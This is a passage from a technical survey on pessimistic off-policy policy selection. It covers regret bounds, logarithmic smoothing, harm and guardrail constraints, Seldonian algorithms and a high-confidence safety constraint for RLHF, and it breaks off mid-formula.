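In the Mountain Car and gridworld experiments, caution sometimes raised average performance and sometimes only delayed improvements. Theory explains part of this pattern. The explanation is simplest for a *contextual bandit*, where each case involves a single decision. For each of n cases, the log records the situation x, the action a that the behaviour policy β chose, and a reward r between 0 and 1. For example, a website might show each visitor one offer and record whether the visitor clicks.

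### A bound on regret

The regret of a choice is its shortfall from the best available policy, π*. Suppose each candidate π has an error margin R(π), and that |V̂(π) − V(π)| ≤ R(π) for all candidates at once. If the margins come from a simultaneous bound, this happens with probability at least 1 − δ. Let π_L be the policy with the highest lower bound, V̂(π) − R(π). Then

V(π_L) ≥ V̂(π_L) − R(π_L) ≥ V̂(π*) − R(π*) ≥ V(π*) − 2R(π*).

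The first and last steps use the margins. The middle step holds because no policy has a higher lower bound than π_L. The regret of π_L is therefore at most 2R(π*).

Now let π_M be the policy with the highest estimate. The same reasoning gives

V(π_M) ≥ V̂(π_M) − R(π_M) ≥ V̂(π*) − R(π_M) ≥ V(π*) − R(π*) − R(π_M),

so the mean objective has a regret of at most R(π*) + R(π_M).

Xiao, Wu and colleagues regard the first result as folklore in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2021), and note that it holds whatever the structure of the problem. The result also accounts for errors in the estimates, which the *CASP* inequality in the Mountain Car section left out when it bounded the performance lost to caution. One R(π*) term is the performance lost to caution, and the other is the possible error in the best policy's estimate.

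The proof assumes more than it needs. It requires a limit on how far every policy's value may be overestimated, but a limit on underestimation only for π*. Buckman and colleagues described this asymmetry, in which overestimates do more harm than underestimates.

### Coverage of one policy or of all

The two limits differ in one term. The mean objective's limit includes the margin of the policy it picks, which is often wide because of the winner's curse. To guarantee small regret in advance with the mean objective, the analyst needs a small margin for every candidate. With the lower-bound objective, only the best policy needs a small margin, and the analyst doesn't have to know which policy that is.

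Suppose β chooses a common action 90% of the time and each of ten rare actions 1% of the time. The common action succeeds in 60% of cases and the rare ones in 30%. The log has 1,000 cases, and the candidates are the eleven policies that each choose one action for every case. With importance sampling, each success of a rare action has a weight of 100, so it adds 0.1 to that action's estimate. A rare action has three successes on average, which gives the correct estimate of 0.30, but seven successes would give an estimate of 0.70.

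At least one of the ten rare actions often looks better than the common one by chance, so the mean objective picks a rare action in about 44% of such logs and loses 0.30 each time. Measuring the common action more precisely would barely help, because the error comes from the estimates for the rare actions.

The lower bound subtracts a margin of 2/√(nβ) from each action's estimated mean, where β is the logged probability of the action. This margin is at least two standard errors, since the weighted reward has a variance of at most 1/β. It is 0.067 for the common action and 0.63 for a rare one, and all eleven estimates fall within their margins in about 99% of logs. In those logs, the lower-bound objective loses at most 0.13, so it can't pick an action that is 0.30 worse than the best. The corresponding limit for the mean objective is 0.70. A rare action would need twelve successes to have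 the highest lower bound, which happens in fewer than one log in a thousand.

Jin, Ren and colleagues (2022) express the difference as a rate in *Policy learning "without" overlap*. Let C* be the lowest probability that β gives to the action π* would take in any situation, and let C be the lowest probability it gives to any action. Apart from logarithmic factors, the guaranteed regret is proportional to 1/√(C*n) for the lower-bound objective and 1/√(Cn) for the mean objective. In the example, C* is 0.9 and C is 0.01, so the mean objective needs about 90 times as much data for the same guarantee.

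The best policy may itself have poor coverage. Jin and colleagues prove that the regret is then at most the smallest value, over all candidates π, of

V(π*) − V(π) + 2R(π).

If a policy 0.02 worse than the best has a margin of 0.03, the policy chosen by the lower-bound objective is at most 0.08 worse than the best, however large the best policy's margin is.

### Regret and the baseline

Low regret does not guarantee an improvement on the baseline. Suppose the best policy is worth 0.70 and has a margin of 0.08, and the baseline is worth 0.60. The lower-bound objective then guarantees only a policy worth at least 0.54. An algorithm that always keeps the baseline never does worse than it, but has a regret of 0.10 in this example.

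The same proof connects the two guarantees. If the baseline π₀ is among the candidates, then π_L has at least as high a lower bound as π₀, and therefore

V(π_L) ≥ V(π₀) − 2R(π₀).

The possible loss relative to the baseline depends on how accurately the analyst can measure the baseline's value. If that value is known exactly, the baseline's margin is zero and the chosen policy can't be worse than the baseline while the margins hold. An organisation that has run its baseline for years knows its value almost exactly. Even with a known baseline, a policy chosen by the mean objective can still fall short of it by as much as R(π_M).

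Jiang and Li's rule in Mountain Car has the same form, so it gives this protection if C is large enough for all 40 bounds to hold at the same time.

### Four ways to set the margin

The proof doesn't include a method for computing R(π). A margin that holds for every policy in a large class can easily be too wide to be useful, and much of the later research is on narrowing it.

Swaminathan and Joachims (2015) cap the importance weights w at some maximum M. They then maximise

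(average of min(w, M)·r) − λ·√(sample variance/n),

where λ sets the strictness. This is *variance-penalised learning*. A policy that owes its high average to a few heavily weighted successes has a large sample variance and gets a lower score. As Sakhi, Aouali and colleagues (2024), in *Logarithmic Smoothing for Pessimistic Off-Policy Evaluation, Selection and Learning*, explain, the penalty comes from an empirical Bernstein inequality, the kind that Thomas and colleagues apply to capped returns.

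The cap biases the estimates. If the best policy takes an action that β chooses 1% of the time, that action's weight is 100, and a cap of 20 removes four fifths of its contribution no matter how large the log is. Jin and colleagues object to capping because the regret may then depend on more than the best policy's coverage. Sakhi and colleagues show that capping the product of weight and reward is better than capping the weight alone. The two methods are equivalent when every reward is 0 or 1.

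Thomas and colleagues use weighted importance sampling, also called *self-normalised* weighting, to search for a candidate. Its estimates can't exceed the largest reward, whereas in the example above ordinary importance sampling would give a rare action with twelve successes an impossible value of 1.2. Kuzborskij and colleagues (2021) combine this estimator with an Efron–Stein bound, which uses how much an estimate changes when one observation is replaced to bound the estimate's variability. Their method doesn't require β to try every action often, but it is meant for choosing among a small number of policies.

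Jin and colleagues leave the weights uncapped. They use the doubly robust estimator and derive a *generalised empirical Bernstein inequality*, which holds for unbounded weights and for a whole class of policies at once. Write βᵢ for the probability that the behaviour policy gave, in case i, to the action that π would take. The margin R(π) is a multiplier c times the largest of these quantities:

- (1/n)·√(Σ 1/βᵢ), summed over all cases;
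- (1/n)·√(Σ 1/βᵢ²), summed over the cases where β took the action that π would take;
- (1/n)·(Σ 1/βᵢ³)^(1/4), summed over all cases and usually smaller than the first.

The first quantity fixes a weakness of the doubly robust estimator, whose measured standard error can be zero when the log contains no example of the actions a policy takes. In the Mountain Car section's example, β took the action once in 1,000 observations and the log had 200 observations. The first quantity is then √(1,000/200) ≈ 2.2 whether or not the action appears in the log, so the policy gets a large penalty. The method requires knowing β's probabilities, and extending it to logs where they have to be estimated remains an open problem.

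The constants are also very large. The guarantee requires

c ≥ 10·√(2·(d·ln(nK²) + ln(16/δ))),

where K is the number of actions. The letter d stands for the Natarajan dimension, the largest number of situations for which the class contains every combination of two alternative actions. In the eleven-action example d is 1, and with δ = 0.05 the multiplier is about 59. Even the common action then has a margin of about 2, although no value can exceed 1. Guaranteeing a regret of 0.1 would take around 2.2 million cases. In practice, Jin and colleagues choose c by cross-validation, which keeps the form of the penalty but gives up the guarantee.

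Their inequality also holds for logs from a behaviour policy β that changed as results came in. Such policies often stop trying actions that look bad, but this doesn't weaken the regret guarantee as long as β keeps taking the best policy's actions often enough.

### Logarithmic smoothing

The fourth technique puts the caution into the estimate itself. Let Xᵢ = wᵢrᵢ be the weighted reward in case i. Sakhi and colleagues state their method in terms of costs, which are negative rewards. In terms of rewards, their estimator is

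V̂_λ(π) = (1/n) · Σ (1/λ)·ln(1 + λXᵢ).

With λ = 0.1, a weighted reward of 1 counts as 0.95, one of 10 counts as 6.9, and one of 100 counts as 24. As λ approaches zero, the estimator becomes ordinary importance sampling.

A slightly looser version of their lower bound has a short proof:

1. The expected value of 1 + λXᵢ is at most 1 + λV(π), which is at most e^(λV(π)).
2. The cases are independent, so the product of all n factors has an expected value of at most e^(nλV(π)).
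3. By Markov's inequality, the product exceeds 1/δ times this amount with probability at most δ.
4. Taking logarithms and dividing by nλ gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

V(π) ≥ V̂_λ(π) − ln(1/δ)/(λn).

The last term is the same for every policy. The policy with the highest lower bound is therefore the one with the highest V̂_λ(π), and the analyst doesn't have to compute a separate penalty. For m candidates, Sakhi and colleagues set λ = √(2·ln(2m/δ)/n) and prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the regret is at most

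(1 + S(π*)) · √(2·ln(2m/δ)/n),

where S(π) is the expected value of X²/(1 + λX). Only the best policy's coverage appears in this limit.

In the eleven-action example, λ is about 0.11, and regret is guaranteed to be at most 0.18 with 95% confidence. With 1,000 cases, this guarantee is enough to rule out all the rare actions. The smoothed estimate for the common action averages 0.57, while a rare action with seven successes gets 0.16 instead of 0.70. Jin and colleagues' guarantee gives no useful bound at this sample size, though it also covers infinite classes of policies and changing behaviour policies.

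To compare the bounds in practice, Sakhi and colleagues turned classification datasets into bandit problems. The features of an item are the situation, the possible labels are the actions, and the correct label earns a reward with high probability. On one dataset, a faulty behaviour policy generated the log and the researchers evaluated a nearly ideal policy. Their results imply that each bound guaranteed the following share of the policy's true reward:

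| Logged cases | Self-normalised, Efron–Stein | Capped weights, empirical Bernstein | Implicit exploration | Logarithmic smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.0% | 8.3% | 62.7% | 63.8% |
| 2,048 | 35.1% | 55.9% | 82.9% | 84.1% |
| 16,384 | 74.3% | 86.2% | 95.9% | 96.5% |

*Implicit exploration*, another recent method, adds a small constant to the denominator of each weight. Logarithmic smoothing improves on it only slightly, but both give far tighter bounds than the two older methods. With 256 cases, the self-normalised bound gives no guarantee.

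The selection experiment used eleven datasets with ten random seeds each, for 110 scenarios. The correct label earned a reward 80% of the time, and any other label earned one 20% of the time. The four candidates were the faulty behaviour policy, a nearly ideal policy, and two policies trained on part of the log. Choosing the policy with the highest estimate, ordinary or self-normalised, sometimes returned one worse than the behaviour policy, which the pessimistic methods never did. Among the pessimistic methods, logarithmic smoothing picked the best policy most often, at about the same rate as the self-normalised estimate.

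No failures in 110 independent scenarios would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to 2.7%, and scenarios that share a dataset are not fully independent. The task was also fairly easy, because every set of candidates contained a nearly ideal policy and the behaviour policy was faulty. Still, the result shows that choosing by the lower bound can avoid bad choices without losing much performance.

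### Searching an infinite class of policies

A correction for m candidates is useless when the analyst trains a policy with continuous parameters, because m is then infinite. Sakhi and colleagues instead use a *PAC-Bayes* bound. They describe a policy as a distribution Q over simple decision rules: for each case it draws a rule from Q and takes the action that the rule prescribes. Before looking at the data, the analyst fixes a reference distribution P, usually one that reproduces the behaviour policy. With probability at least 1 − δ, every Q then satisfies

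V(Q) ≥ V̂_λ(Q) − [KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ)]/(λn).

Here V̂_λ is a variant of the smoothed estimator that smooths 1/β instead of the whole weight, and KL(Q‖P) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far Q is from P. The penalty for searching therefore depends on how far the chosen policy is from the reference, not on how many policies were considered. With 10,000 cases, λ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the last term is 0.03 when the divergence is 0 and 0.08 when it is 5.

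This bound can support either type of guarantee, because it limits regret and the analyst can also compare it directly with the baseline's value. Sakhi and colleagues trained policies by maximising the bound in 200 scenarios based on four datasets. On average, the bound certified 26% of the largest possible improvement over the behaviour policy, and the policies actually achieved 37%. Policies trained with implicit exploration performed about as well, but their certified improvement was lower.

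Haddouche and Sakhi (2026), in *Sequential Off-Policy Learning with Logarithmic Smoothing*, point out that this method's regret guarantee contains a variance term that doesn't disappear even if the behaviour policy is already optimal, so the guarantee can't shrink faster than 1/√n. They adjust the estimator to get faster convergence under mild conditions, and extend the method to policies that an organisation repeatedly retrains and redeploys.

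### Pessimistic, greedy and optimistic rules

Jin and colleagues also prove that, apart from logarithmic factors, no method can improve on their rate across all problems in which the best policy has coverage C*. How far this supports pessimism depends on the set of problems considered. Xiao and colleagues consider a different set and reach a different conclusion.

They consider k actions with no differences between situations, and nᵢ logged trials of action i. Their rules pick the action with the highest value of

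(average reward of action i) + α/√nᵢ.

A negative α gives the lower-bound objective, and α = 0 gives the mean objective, called greedy in the paper. A positive α gives an *optimistic* rule, which favors uncertain actions. Optimism is common when an algorithm can keep experimenting, because trying an uncertain action provides information. Here the log is fixed, so there seems to be no reason to use an optimistic rule.

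Xiao and colleagues compare the rules by their worst-case expected regret (a *minimax* criterion) over all reward distributions, with the numbers of trials fixed. No rule can guarantee an expected regret much below 1/√n_min, where n_min is the number of trials of the least-tried action. Every rule in the family achieves this up to a logarithmic factor if α is between −√(2·ln(k/δ)) and √(2·ln(k/δ)) for a suitable δ. Pessimistic, greedy and optimistic rules are therefore equally good by this criterion.

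The two results are compatible. The worst case of Xiao and colleagues includes problems in which the least-tried action is the best one, and no method can reliably detect this from the data. Jin and colleagues exclude those problems by requiring the log to cover the best policy. In the remaining problems, a bad action that the log covers poorly can cause a wrong choice under the mean objective but not under the lower-bound objective.

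On individual problems the rules behave very differently:

| Rule | When its regret guarantee is small |
|---|---|
| Pessimistic | The log contains many trials of at least one good action |
| Optimistic | For some good action, the log contains many trials of every worse action |
| Greedy | Some good action and every action worse than it have many trials |

The greedy guarantee is therefore small only where the other two are also small. The optimistic rule does well when every bad action has many trials, because the upper bounds of those actions are then low and the rule picks a good action instead.

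A change to the eleven-action example shows how pessimism can do worse than choosing by the mean. Suppose one of the rare actions succeeds 90% of the time. It averages nine successes in 1,000 cases but needs twelve to have the highest lower bound. The lower-bound objective selects it in about one log in five, while the mean objective selects it in almost four in five. The guarantee of 2R(π*) still holds, but it equals 1.26 and is therefore meaningless.

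Xiao and colleagues argue that such cases are less common than those that favour pessimism. They suppose that m of the k actions, chosen at random, have unlimited data and the others have one trial each. The pessimistic rule then has a lower regret limit than the optimistic one with probability at least 1 − m!(k − m)!/k!. That minimum is 50% when one of two actions has unlimited data, and 99.6% when five of ten do. In their simulations, likewise, each rule was best on half the problems with two actions, and the pessimistic rule became the best on nearly all of them as the number of actions grew.

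Real logs, however, don't cover actions at random. When a competent baseline generated the log, the well-tried actions are mostly decent, which favours pessimism even more. A log from a poor policy that neglected the good actions favours optimism, but an organisation that must avoid bad outcomes would be unlikely to choose an action it has barely tried.

Xiao and colleagues prove that, even with two actions, no adaptive rule can do nearly as well as the best rule for each problem. A rule that picks the first action unless the second leads by a clear margin almost never errs when the first is much better. A rule that instead favors the second action in the same way almost never errs when the second is much better. No single rule can be as accurate as both, so for any rule there are problems on which its regret is arbitrarily many times that of a rule suited to the problem.

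One criterion that favours pessimism divides the regret on each problem by the error an analyst would make in estimating the best action's value if told which action was best. Under this criterion, the pessimistic rule is optimal up to a factor of about √(ln n), while the greedy and optimistic rules can do arbitrarily worse. If rewards have a standard deviation of 1 and the best action has 10,000 trials, its standard error is 0.01, so a regret of 0.3 is 30 standard errors and counts heavily. With ten trials, the standard error is 0.32, so the same regret is less than one standard error and counts for little.

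This criterion discounts regret in exactly the cases where pessimism does badly. Xiao and colleagues therefore present the result as a characterisation of pessimism, which works well when the log contains good information about the best action's value. Whether to judge a method by this criterion is a value judgement that can't be settled mathematically.

### Sequences of decisions

Jin, Yang and Wang (2021) extend the regret argument to problems with many steps. Their algorithm works backwards from the last step and subtracts an uncertainty penalty from the estimated value of each action in each state. If the penalties cover the errors at every step, the regret is at most twice the expected total penalty along the best policy's path. Penalties for states and actions that the best policy never reaches don't add to this bound. With 20 steps and a penalty of 0.01 at each, the regret is at most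 0.4.

Liu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration*, also make the backward calculation more conservative. They show that in certain settings the modified calculation finds approximately the best policy among those that stay within the states and actions covered by the log. This matches the bandit result that choosing a policy by its lower bound can do about as well as any well-covered policy, but not necessarily as well as the best policy overall.

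*Conservative Q-learning* is a widely used method for neural networks, which can't count visits to each state. A network learns Q(s, a), the expected future reward after taking action a in state s. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Conservative State Value Estimation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, write its training objective as the usual prediction error plus

α · (average Q for actions chosen by another policy − average Q for actions chosen by the behaviour policy).

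Minimising this sum lowers the learned values of actions that the other policy favours and raises those of actions typical of the log. With a large enough α, the learned value of each state in the data is a lower bound on its true value. Chen and colleagues say the method is often too pessimistic in practice. Their method, which penalises unfamiliar states instead of unfamiliar actions, outperformed conservative Q-learning on simulated control tasks.

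Their guarantee compares the new policy with the behaviour policy, not the best policy. With high probability, the new policy is worse than the behaviour policy by at most a sampling-error term minus the new policy's estimated improvement. The guarantee for SPIBB in the gridworld section is similar. During training, their algorithm adjusts α to keep the gap between familiar and unfamiliar states near a target, so the α used in practice doesn't correspond to any particular error probability.

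### Caution about outcomes as well as estimates

All of these guarantees concern average reward. Wan, Li and Wu (2026), in *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits*, extend the regret proof to objectives that also depend on how rewards vary. For each level t, they estimate the probability that a policy's reward is t or less, which gives the whole distribution of its rewards. R(π) is now a margin for the largest error in these probabilities. If the objective changes by at most L times the largest error, the policy with the highest lower bound loses at most 2L·R(π*) on that objective.

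One such objective is the mean minus half the variance. The first section compared a policy that succeeds 66% of the time with one that always earns 0.62, and the lower bound on the mean was higher for the steady policy only while data were scarce. Under the new objective, the variable policy is worth 0.66 − 0.11 = 0.55 and the steady one 0.62, so a cautious chooser prefers the steady policy however large the log becomes.

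The regret limit for risk-aware objectives still shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so Wan and colleagues conclude that these objectives add no statistical difficulty. But the limit is also proportional to L, which for rewards between 0 and 1 is 1 for the mean and 10 for the average of the most extreme 10% of outcomes. Matching the guarantee for the mean would therefore take about 100 times as much data.

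Wan and colleagues also criticise how Jin and colleagues treat actions that β never takes. If a policy would take such an action in even one logged case, Jin and colleagues give the policy an estimate of minus infinity. Wan and colleagues instead add the share of such cases to the margin, so the margin widens by 0.02 for a policy that does this in 2% of cases. This repair is sensible, but it doesn't require estimating the whole distribution, because an analyst interested only in the mean could count those cases as having zero reward, the worst possible value.

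Wan and colleagues' argument that no method can achieve a faster rate for these objectives has a gap. They assume that, for every reward level, the best policy is at least as likely as any other to exceed it, but a policy can be best by the chosen measure without meeting this condition. In the example above, the steady policy is best but never earns more than 0.62, while the variable one earns a reward of 1 in 66% of cases. The assumption does hold when every reward is 0 or 1, so the conclusion may still be true. Wan and colleagues report only theoretical results and leave sequences of decisions to future work.

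## Safety measured separately from performance: guardrails and harm limits

The bounds so far concern only reward, but harm is often a separate quantity. A hospital may want more recoveries without exceeding a certain rate of serious side effects, and a company may want to keep more users without sending many more text messages. The analyst then has to estimate each policy's average reward, V(π), and its average on some numerical measure of harm, H(π). The aim is to maximise V(π) while keeping H(π) at or below a limit h.

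### A reward bound does not limit harm

Suppose a hospital has tried three policies on 2,000 patients each and wants serious side effects in at most 2% of cases. The 95% bounds assume normal errors:

| Policy | Success rate | Lower bound on success | Side-effect rate | Upper bound on side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 70% | 68.3% | 2.4% | 3.0% |
| E | 68% | 66.3% | 1.7% | 2.2% |
| F | 66% | 64.3% | 1.2% | 1.6% |

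Maximizing either the mean or the lower bound of the success rate alone selects D. Ten times as much data with the same rates would raise D's lower bound to 69.5%, but D would still harm 2.4% of patients. Requiring the estimated side-effect rate to be at most 2% excludes D and selects E. Requiring the upper bound on that rate to be at most 2% also excludes E and selects F.

A cautious analyst therefore judges harm by an upper bound. If higher values of the safety outcome are better, as with the share of patients without side effects, the analyst uses a lower bound instead.

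An analyst can still choose policies by mean reward. Lee, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) point out in *COptiDICE* that errors in estimated reward may be tolerable if they leave the policies in roughly the right order. But a cost limit depends on the absolute value of the estimated cost, so an error in that estimate can admit a harmful policy. An analyst who also needs assurance that reward won't fall can add a lower bound on reward as another constraint.

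Rare harms need a different formula. If none of 2,000 patients had a side effect, the estimated standard error and the upper bound from the normal approximation would both be zero. An exact calculation gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n, where n is the number of patients, or 0.15% in this case. Certifying a limit of 0.1% would take about 3,000 patients with no side effects.

### Why optimising up to an estimated limit overshoots

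Policies that earn more reward often cause more harm. The best policy whose estimated harm is within the limit therefore tends to be right at the limit, so if the estimate is even slightly too low, the policy's true harm exceeds the limit.

*Empirical Welfare Maximization with Constraints* (Sun, 2021) studies this problem for welfare programmes with a budget. Suppose a programme admits everyone below some income threshold, and raising the threshold increases both the benefit and the cost. The rule based on estimated cost raises the threshold until that estimate equals the budget. If the estimation errors are symmetric, the true cost exceeds the budget in about half of all datasets. More data makes the overruns smaller but no less frequent.

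Searching among many policies makes it more likely that the chosen one exceeds the harm limit. This is the winner's curse again, with errors that make harm look too low. Suppose ten attractive policies each have a true side-effect rate of 2.2%, and their estimates have independent errors with a standard error of 0.3 percentage points. The chance that at least one appears to meet a 2% limit is about 95%. If the test instead requires a 95% upper bound, corrected for ten comparisons, to be within the limit, that chance falls to 0.6%.

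Sun also constructs a case in which people can miss out on benefits when the budget is enforced using estimated costs, however much data there is. Suppose people in a middle band of incomes would benefit at no cost, and admitting everyone below the band uses exactly the whole budget. The best threshold is at the top of the band. If the estimated cost is slightly too low, the threshold lands above the band and the policy goes over budget, while if the estimate is slightly too high, the threshold lands below the band and everyone in it misses out. Each mistake happens in about half of datasets.

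Sun's remedy, the *mistake-controlling rule*, tightens the budget to allow for estimation error in all the policies' costs at once. This sacrifices some benefit, and Sun proves that part of the loss is unavoidable. Two populations can be too similar for the data to distinguish, even though the best policy for one uses exactly the budget there and slightly exceeds it in the other. Therefore, under fairly weak conditions, no rule can both reliably stay within budget and reliably find the best permitted policy for every such population.

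Sun applied the rule to Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people on low incomes, using data from a 2008 experiment in Oregon. The income threshold could vary with the number of children, but the programme could cost no more than the existing one. The mistake-controlling rule set eligibility below the existing level, because costs varied so much between households that it was hard to verify that a policy met the budget. Sun's other rule can exceed the budget when the extra benefit is worth more than the overrun, and it expanded eligibility for many households, especially those with children. It suits a budget that can be exceeded for enough benefit, but not a harm limit that must hold whatever the benefit.

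### Limits on estimated cost and on its upper bound in simulations

Lee and colleagues compare the two kinds of limit in sequential problems. Their algorithm, COptiDICE, estimates how much more or less often each state and action would occur under a new policy than in the log. It uses these ratios as weights to estimate reward and cost. A simple version limits the estimated cost, while the full version limits an upper bound on the cost.

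To get the upper bound, the algorithm finds the reweighting of the logged data that maximizes the cost. The reweighted data must stay within a Kullback–Leibler divergence of ε from the original and must still describe a consistent flow from state to state. As a one-step example, suppose that 10 of 100 logged cases have a cost of 1 and the others 0, which gives an estimated cost of 0.10. With ε = 0.0135, the highest estimate that a permitted reweighting can produce is about 0.15, close to the ordinary 95% bound.

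The main test used 10,000 runs on randomly generated environments like those in the gridworld section, with a cost limit of 0.1 and datasets of 10 to 2,000 trajectories. When the behaviour policy had a cost of 0.09, within the limit, the plain estimated model with an estimated cost limit severely exceeded the true limit on small datasets and didn't improve the reward. A version of SPIBB with a cost limit and the simple version of COptiDICE did better on both counts, but the full version of COptiDICE kept to the limit much more strictly.

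The difference was clearer when the behaviour policy had a cost of 0.11. All methods without an upper bound then far exceeded the limit, including SPIBB, which stays close to the behaviour policy and so preserves its harm. Caution that protects reward can therefore make a policy less safe. Only the full version generally met the limit, but it earned lower reward on very small datasets. These results are average costs, so they don't show what share of runs exceeded the limit.

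In simulated robot-control tasks, the simple version again frequently exceeded the limit, while the full version exceeded it less often. Each of these results averages only five runs. Lee and colleagues treat ε as an adjustable setting, so in practice the upper bound has no stated error probability. Larger values of ε gave more cautious policies.

Methods that train neural networks face the same problem in their cost estimates. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) explains that taking the minimum over noisy cost estimates underestimates the cost. Its method trains several cost estimators and checks an upper bound based on all of them against the limit, which permits fewer policies. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LexiSafe*, limit the expected cost without such a bound, but penalise underestimates more than overestimates when training their estimator.

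### Guardrails in an online experiment

Companies that run online experiments often distinguish a *goal outcome*, which they want to raise, from *guardrail outcomes*, which they don't want to damage. *SNPL* presents a method for this setting, safe noisy policy learning, with researchers from Cornell and Meta among its authors. For each guardrail j, the user chooses a tolerance wⱼ, which is zero or negative. The method must satisfy

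Pr[Vⱼ(π) < (1 + wⱼ)·Vⱼ(π₀) for at least one guardrail j] ≤ δ,

where π is the policy it returns, π₀ is the baseline, and Vⱼ is the average of outcome j. If 40% of users stay under the baseline, a tolerance of zero requires at least 40% to stay under the new policy, and a tolerance of −0.1 requires at least 36%. For a guardrail that should stay low, such as spending, the method uses an upper bound.

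The guarantee covers all the guardrails together, so a policy with two guardrails has two chances to fail. With thousands of candidate policies, a correction for every combination makes the bounds very wide. Data splitting avoids this correction but leaves less data for both selection and testing. Safe noisy policy learning instead uses all the data for both, as follows:

1. For each candidate, compute how far its bounds clear the guardrail requirements, and record the smallest of these margins.
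2. Add random noise to this margin and to the threshold of zero. Put the candidate on a shortlist if its noisy margin exceeds the noisy threshold, and stop when the shortlist has η policies.
3. Recompute the bounds, without noise, for the policies on the shortlist.
4. From those that meet every guardrail requirement, return the one with the highest estimated goal outcome. If none does, keep the baseline.

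The last step optimizes mean performance subject to constraints on bounds. The noise in the second step makes the selection *stable*, meaning that replacing one observation changes the probability of any given shortlist by a factor of at most e^ε. The technique comes from differential privacy, the study of how to release results without revealing much about any one person. Because each observation has so little influence, the shortlist is almost independent of the data, and a small correction to the error probability accounts for the remaining dependence.

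With ε = γ/√n, the corrected error probability is

(δ − ξ)·exp(−γ²/2 − γ·√(ln(2/ξ)/2)),

where ξ is any number between 0 and δ that makes the result as large as possible. The experiments used δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.1, which gives about 0.081. A γ of 0.5 would reduce it to about 0.035.

The advantage comes from having fewer policies to correct for. The experiments had 2,949 candidates, two guardrails and a shortlist of ten. Dividing 0.1 among all 5,898 combinations of candidate and guardrail gives a multiplier of about 4.15 standard errors, while dividing 0.081 among the shortlist's 20 gives about 2.65. With the smaller multiplier, roughly 40% of the data is enough for the same margin.

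The method has two versions. The finite-sample version applies an empirical Bernstein inequality to importance-weighted outcomes, and its guarantee holds for any number of independent observations. The asymptotic version uses doubly robust estimates and a normal approximation. It also simulates the correlations between the estimates, so it needs less correction when policies are similar. Its bounds are narrower, but its guarantee holds only in the limit of a large sample.

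#### Results for text messages

The data came from a randomised experiment at a large consumer technology company that measured user retention and the cost of text messages. Retention was both the goal and a guardrail, so it was not allowed to fall, while the cost of messages could rise by up to 50%. The researchers used most of the dataset's roughly 1.2 million observations to build the candidate policies, which left around 13,000 for selection. They drew samples of various sizes from these and repeated each selection 300 times.

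The experiments compared the noisy method with data splitting, using 25%, 50% or 75% of the data for selection, and with a full correction for every candidate. The noisy method and the full correction never returned a policy that violated a guardrail. Data splitting also had no violations with finite-sample bounds. With asymptotic bounds, its violation rate was below 10% on samples larger than 500, but reached 44% on smaller samples when 75% of the data went to selection.

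That 44% is a share of only the runs that returned a new policy. The guarantee's 10% limit applies to all runs, so the 44% alone doesn't show that the limit was breached.

With finite-sample bounds and 12,000 observations, the noisy method replaced the baseline in 99.3% of runs, compared with 34% for the best alternative, and the noisy method's average gain in retention was 150% larger. With asymptotic bounds and 1,000 observations, the noisy method replaced the baseline about 50% more often than the best alternative. With 4,000 observations, it still replaced the baseline most often, but the full correction had the larger average gain because it could choose among all 2,949 policies.

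A synthetic test with clearer differences between policies gave the opposite result. It used 1,000 observations and asymptotic bounds, and no method violated a guardrail:

| Method | Baseline replaced, 2,500 candidates | Average gain | Baseline replaced, 500 candidates | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data splitting, 25% for selection | 51% | 0.051 | 47% | 0.046 |
| Correction for every candidate | 54% | 0.036 | 63% | 0.050 |
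| Noisy shortlist | 20% | 0.024 | 19% | 0.021 |

The amount of noise probably explains much of this contrast. The published formulas and settings imply that the noise added to each policy's margin in the text-message experiment has a scale of at least 3,200/√n. With 8,000 observations, that is about 36, while the outcomes range only from 0 to 1. A policy that clears the guardrails by 0.1 is then less than 1% more likely to pass the noisy comparison than one that misses by 0.1, so the shortlist is close to a random choice of ten policies.

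The comparison omits an obvious alternative, which is to draw ten candidates at random before looking at the data and correct only for those ten. This would need no stability correction. A random shortlist works well if most candidates are good. In the text-message experiment, the researchers had already used over a million observations to build candidates with good trade-offs between retention and cost. In the synthetic test, the candidates came from a simple grid of thresholds.

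### Seldonian algorithms

The approach of Thomas and colleagues to policy improvement is a special case of a broader framework. *Seldonian algorithms*, which take their name from a character in Isaac Asimov's fiction, let the user define unsafe behaviour separately from the objective. Thomas and several co-authors presented the framework in the journal *Science* in 2019. The user supplies a function g, which is positive when a solution is unsafe, and an error probability δ. An algorithm is Seldonian if

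Pr[g(returned solution) ≤ 0] ≥ 1 − δ.

For the hospital, g would be the true side-effect rate minus 0.02. A problem can have several such functions, and the solution can be any trained model, such as a classifier that must treat two groups alike. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), an earlier account of the framework, notes that the work on policy improvement considered only reinforcement learning and had only one constraint, an increase in expected return.

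The usual design keeps the earlier algorithm's candidate search, held-out test and "No Solution Found" result, but the test now puts an upper bound on g. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes it as an advantage that users can state a limit directly, such as a probability of harm of at most 5%, instead of tuning a penalty weight. It also notes that a Seldonian algorithm can certify the solution it returns but can't regulate one that somebody else has already trained.

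### A harm limit for language-model training

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, including Thomas, 2025) applies the Seldonian framework to language models. The policy is the language model, the situation is a prompt and the action is an answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers. A *reward model* learns to predict their choices, and training then adjusts the language model to produce answers with high predicted reward.

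In 2023, Dai and colleagues introduced Safe RLHF, which collects separate judgements of helpfulness and harmfulness. A reward model learns from the helpfulness judgements and a *cost model* from the harmfulness judgements. Training then maximises average reward while keeping average cost at or below zero and the model close to its starting point. The cost limit applies to an estimated average, with no allowance for uncertainty.

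Chittepu and colleagues' method, HC-RLHF, changes the constraint during training and adds a test. The search looks for the model with the highest average reward for which

(average cost) + K·(standard deviation of cost) ≤ τ,

where τ is the cost limit and

K = 4·t_B/√B + 2·t_m/√m.

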